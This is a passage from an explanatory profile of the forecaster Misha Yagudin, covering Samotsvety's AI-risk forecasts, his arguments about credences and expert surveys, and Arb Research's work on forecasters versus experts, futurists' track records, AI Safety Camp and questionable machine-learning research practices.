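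Yagudin commented on the group's last forecast, from October 2024, but gave no probabilities for it. Samotsvety (2024) gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic. The six AI forecasts ran from 1% to 40%. One forecaster explained that the 40% assumed a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and 20% if it did not ($0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$). The AI forecasts include misuse and wars fought with AI, so they aren't comparable with the takeover figure from 2022.

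AI systems now prove theorems that had been open for decades and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they have not replaced most human labour. At this rate, the 32% forecast from September 2022 looks too low, and even 2041 looks late as the date for a 50% chance. The takeover forecasts are harder to judge, because fast progress in AI's abilities doesn't settle whether people will keep control of it.

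### His own arguments

Yagudin's personal views are scattered through forum comments, most of them short. In one of the longest, he replied to a reader of the September forecasts who had asked whether any consensus among AI researchers could change the group's forecasts by ten percentage points. (The comment is his, judging by Lifland's mention of "Misha's comment" in a reply.) Lifland gave expert surveys little weight, because researchers had given very different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Yagudin was more open to such surveys. He was surprised that, in a survey of researchers who work on language, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve every important practical problem in their field. The result moved him somewhat towards expecting later AGI and lower risk.

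He was less sure how to use another result from the same survey. 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but they seemed to have read the question in very different ways. He also wanted to know why researchers held their views, and said new findings about how performance improves with scale could shift his forecast by ten points. This seems a sensible way to use surveys, although the result that influenced him most now looks like a poor guide to the speed of progress.

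In another exchange, a commenter doubted that anyone knew most of the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument to within a factor of ten. Yagudin answered "Sorta kinda, yes?" The Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grant-making programme, was offering prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI risk. He thought a convincing case for putting any one of Carlsmith's steps below 10%, without raising the others, would probably win the main prize. The commenter replied that this was about best guesses, not how uncertain they were. In cancer trials, a drug can look 50% better than its rivals while the data still allow for no benefit. The commenter had the better argument, since a prize for a surprising argument doesn't show that the existing numbers are well founded.

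Yagudin could also be sceptical of work done in the name of AI safety, and wrote that he was "confused about the relevance of Ought's work to AI alignment". Ought, a research organisation where Lifland had once worked, won early support for testing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of breaking hard questions into small pieces that people or machines could answer separately. It then moved on to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Yagudin thought Elicit was "really cool" but saw little connection to alignment, and asked for someone to make the case for one.

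His most general argument is about changes of mind. Suppose, Yagudin wrote, that you put something at 10% but think there is a 50% chance that you will later put it at 30% or more. Then you should already be at 15% or higher, because half of 30% is 15% even if the other half of the time you end up at zero. In general, today's credence should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each:

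$$p = \sum_i P(e_i)\,p_i$$

where $e_i$ is a piece of evidence you might receive and $p_i$ is what you would believe after receiving it. It follows that the chance of your credence tripling can't be more than one in three. One of the replies calls this "Joe's rule", so Yagudin was probably responding to an essay by Carlsmith about people who can foresee that they will worry more about AI later and yet don't worry more now. The same reply noted that there is no matching limit on the way down. Someone at 10% can consistently expect a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as the other 40% leads to 17.5%.

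Samotsvety's members had already argued over this principle in October 2022, when their monthly estimate for a strike on London rose from 0.012% to 0.02%. Sempere thought the rise showed that the March forecast had not allowed enough for future shocks. Other members answered that the earlier forecast covered only March, so the two numbers were about different events. They had the stronger case. Even for a single event, a credence can double up to half the time without inconsistency, and this one had not quite doubled. The jump in the AGI forecast a few months later doesn't break the rule either, unless the forecasters could have predicted it.

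## What is Arb Research, and what has he done there?

Arb is a consultancy that Yagudin founded with Gavin Leech in 2021. Clients pay it to answer their questions. The EA Forum's entry *Arb* lists the company's main fields as forecasting, AI and pandemic preparedness.

Leech was working towards a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol when the firm began. He had previously spent three years as a data scientist at the insurer AXA, and had modelled COVID-19 for EpidemicForecasting.org, one of the projects that FHI's research scholars worked on. Since 2021 he has run ESPR, the summer camp that Yagudin had hoped some readers of his olympiad books would attend. There is no known account of how the two men met.

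In a job advertisement in *Who's hiring?* (2022), a thread on the EA Forum, Arb said that in its first six months it had worked on forecasting, vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics, grantmaking, choosing between causes, and large-scale data collection. It was also helping with an AI talent programme run by Emergent Ventures, a grant scheme, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Arb acknowledged that "consulting is reactive", but said it only took work it thought important. A later advertisement listed a philosophy PhD, two college dropouts and a superforecaster among the staff, who worked remotely but had spent half of 2022 in one place.

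Leech names Schmidt Futures, Open Philanthropy and the Institute for Progress as clients. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of effective altruist causes, and the Institute for Progress is a think tank. Arb has studied questions including where best to run a vaccine trial and how elite education helps students. Few of the amounts it has received are public, but Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — AI Governance Retreat* lists a $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2025 for a four-day retreat for people working on AI governance.

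### Do forecasters beat experts?

By 2022 many people interested in forecasting believed that amateurs with good track records could forecast better than professionals, including intelligence analysts with access to classified information. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that had tested this. Open Philanthropy funded the review, which took 2.1 person-weeks.

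They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly little evidence comparing forecasters with experts, and much of it was poorly analysed. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished at the time, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. In other studies, the experts had goals other than accuracy, or there were too few of them to make a good combined forecast.

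The best-known claim was that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by 30%. Washington Post columnist David Ignatius had reported something similar in November 2013, and people later justified the claim with a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein managed the forecasting tournament for IARPA. He and his colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts traded on a classified prediction market, while the Good Judgment Project, the academic team behind the company Good Judgment, combined forecasts that people had entered in surveys. The analysts' market got a Brier score of 0.23, averaged over the life of each question, and the project's best method got 0.15, which is 34.7% better when calculated from the unrounded scores.

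That method took the latest forecasts from a selection of people and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. One common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

With $a = 2$, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84.5%. The adjustment is meant to correct for the caution of forecasters who each know only part of the evidence, which makes their average more cautious than the forecast of someone who knew all of it.

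Leech and Yagudin objected that the study compared two ways of combining forecasts as much as two groups of people. The Good Judgment Project had also run a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse. Weighting and adjusting the analysts' forecasts the way the project did its own might have closed much of the gap. They were 85% confident in this part of the review.

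At first they made part of the mistake themselves, by writing that superforecasters had produced the winning forecasts. A commenter pointed out that the pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin defended the wording by quoting a 2017 paper by the project's own researchers that described the result in the same way. He also argued that the best of the methods must be "superforecaster level or above" by construction. But the accuracy of a combined forecast doesn't show whose forecasts went into it. The next day he and Leech decided to revise the post, and Arb wrote to Good Judgment, which confirmed within a week that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Yagudin added that he now knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market, so the famous claim had even less support than the review had first found.

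Good Judgment still thought its methods had performed well. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replied that a market of superforecasters had run the following year, and that the company's chief data scientist had found no statistically significant difference between it and the winning method. That method had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before, so the superforecasters might have beaten them too. The executives presented this only as the closest comparison the available data allowed. It is suggestive, but it combines results from two different years, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none.

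Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, doubted that the study was about expertise, because intelligence analysts specialise and an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Leech agreed that the study was not much evidence either way, and said the aim had been to stop people treating it as strong evidence in favour of forecasters.

The review also covered AI. Leech and Yagudin gave 40% confidence to the view that expertise might matter a good deal in fields as complex as machine learning, and that it might be better to look for good forecasters among the people who work in them. This argument is a reason to be cautious about the AI forecasts that Samotsvety published six months later. The Institute for Progress later published an expanded version of the review, as Leech noted in *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*

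### Yagudin on markets and pools

In the comments, Yagudin noted as an "interesting side-finding" that prediction markets seemed "notably worse than cleverly aggregated prediction pools", at least when trading was as light as in play-money markets. A market price changes only when somebody trades, and in a thinly traded market a wrong price can survive because there is little to gain by correcting it. A pool counts everyone's forecast, and whoever runs it can give more weight to people who have been right before.

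His best evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, whose market did worse than its surveys even though similar people had forecast through both. The commenter who had corrected him on superforecasters asked how anyone could know that the method of combining forecasts was responsible. Two other possible explanations were that the project's forecasters had received $150 gift cards for a year's work and that analysts may trust secret information too much. Yagudin claimed only that the method was "likely partly" the cause. He didn't point out that neither alternative explains the difference between the project's market and its surveys.

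According to a footnote in the review, the project rewarded its survey forecasters on a Brier score averaged over the time each question was open, which Sempere and Lawsen showed can reward exaggeration. The traders were rewarded under a different rule. Some of the pool's lead may therefore come from forecasters trying to do well on the same measure that Goldstein used to compare the two groups.

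When another reader said that commercial prediction markets had advanced enormously, Yagudin answered that he used them himself and had seen nothing that crucially changed his assessment. He cited Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, leaders of the Good Judgment Project, who had found it "stubbornly hard" to improve markets but had gradually improved polls. He also said he would be excited to be proven wrong. His claim looks right for the thin markets in these studies, though he conceded there were not many of them. It may not apply to large markets where people trade heavily with real money.

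### Scoring old predictions

Arb's next well-known project came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people who make long-range predictions are usually wrong. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) describes working with Leech and Yagudin to test this on the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these science fiction writers because they are known as the "Big Three" and are famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions.

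Arb used only their non-fiction. In about eight weeks it did the following:

1. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of what the three had written outside fiction.
2. It searched them by pattern-matching and by hand for predictions related to technology.
3. It estimated how far ahead each prediction looked. Most had no date, so Arb generally filled in the average for that author's dated predictions.
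4. Contractors helped to mark each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and to rate its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

Karnofsky then kept the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The figures below leave out the ambiguous ones:

| Correct predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
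| About technology alone | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Technology, difficult and dated | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was quite impressive, Clarke's was solid though harder to judge, and Heinlein's was bad. He concluded that careful people guessing off the cuff had done reasonably well, and that AI forecasts based on much more work deserve to be taken seriously.

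The results depend heavily on the scoring. Counting the 69 ambiguous predictions as misses lowers the overall hit rate from 44% to 37%. Undated predictions are a bigger problem, because the date Arb filled in could determine whether one had come true yet. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their corrections. One reader questioned a point given to Heinlein for predicting that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. A team member agreed, changed the score to ambiguous and offered the reader $10, though the reader thought "ambiguous" was still too generous.

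A few months later Dan Luu, who writes about software, reached a much less favourable verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu 2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best with 10%, while Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Linch (2022) shared the essay on the EA Forum and presented it as an argument against Karnofsky and Arb, and as evidence against effective altruists' current long-range forecasts.

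The two studies looked at different people, so both sets of scores could be right. But neither offers a good way to interpret a hit rate. Karnofsky admitted that there was no clear benchmark and that readers had to judge the predictions' difficulty for themselves. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but they are guesses made decades later about what had seemed obvious at the time. The study refutes the idea that long-range predictions are always worthless. It gives much weaker support to any particular forecast about AI, because AI would be a larger change than almost anything these three writers predicted correctly.

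Luu's explanation of what makes predictions accurate is closer to Arb's earlier review. The accurate predictors in the essay, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject deeply, and Leech and Yagudin suspected that such knowledge would matter in machine learning.

### AI Safety Camp

In January 2024 Sam Holton posted Arb's impact assessment of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field form teams and try a research project. Such programmes are difficult to assess because some participants would have gone into the field anyway.

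Readers left 23 comments, some about which camps to count and what to compare them with. Leech replied that Holton's main estimates already used only the online camps, and accepted that the report could have stressed more clearly that they probably didn't generalise. Based on his own time at the camp, he thought its main benefit was encouragement, which he guessed worked twenty times better in person.

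He also argued against a direct comparison with MATS, a more selective training programme in AI safety. As he remembered it, AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, whereas MATS accepted around 3% in 2023. A programme that takes 3% will probably have more successful alumni whatever it teaches them, so counting successes would overstate the effect of its training. But Leech was not a neutral judge. He had been a participant in the camp, his CV lists him as a reviewer of its applicants from 2018 to 2022, and he co-founded the firm that assessed it.

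### Papers, and Arb since 2024

Yagudin co-authored two papers with Leech and others in 2024. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* surveys problems drawn up for AI2050, a Schmidt Futures programme. Some are technical, such as making AI systems reliable and getting their goals to match people's. Others concern economic disruption, relations between states, and what people will do with their lives once machines can do so much. For each problem, the paper outlines the area, reviews recent work and suggests ways forward.

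*Questionable practices in machine learning* lists more than forty ways to make an AI model look better than it is without outright fraud. One is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and the model can remember the answers. Another is what the paper calls baseline nerfing, where researchers tune their own model carefully but run its rivals with poor settings. Researchers can also train a model many times from different random starting points and report only the best run. If luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of twenty runs will typically beat the average by almost two points, which could be enough to claim a record.

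In February 2026 Arb published a follow-up on contamination. It found that the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, contained close equivalents of every test problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. Arb's website does not list Yagudin as an author.

Arb was a part-time job for at least one of its founders until 2024. In *August and Tiber*, the first issue of his newsletter, Leech wrote that he and Yagudin had spent a week in Copenhagen that July planning Arb's strategy. Both were working full-time on Arb for the first time, and they were deciding "whether to scale or maximise fun". Leech was also head of research for the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 and 2025, and he and its host wrote *The Scaling Era*, a book on the development of AI.

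The firm has stayed small. Its review of 2025, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, reports 37 completed projects with the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff, or about one project per person every seven weeks. Most of the work was private, as in earlier years, so the public projects are a small part of what Yagudin has done there and may not be representative.

That review, from December 2025, lists him second among its 27 authors and is the latest dated evidence of his work at Arb. Yagudin's undated biography on the Institute for Progress website says that he co-runs Arb and Samotsvety, and that he co-founded and advises Quantified Intuitions, a non-profit concerned with how people reason and form beliefs. In his CV, updated in 2026, Leech still describes his job as "co-leading" Arb but doesn't name the other leader. There is no known announcement that Yagudin has left.
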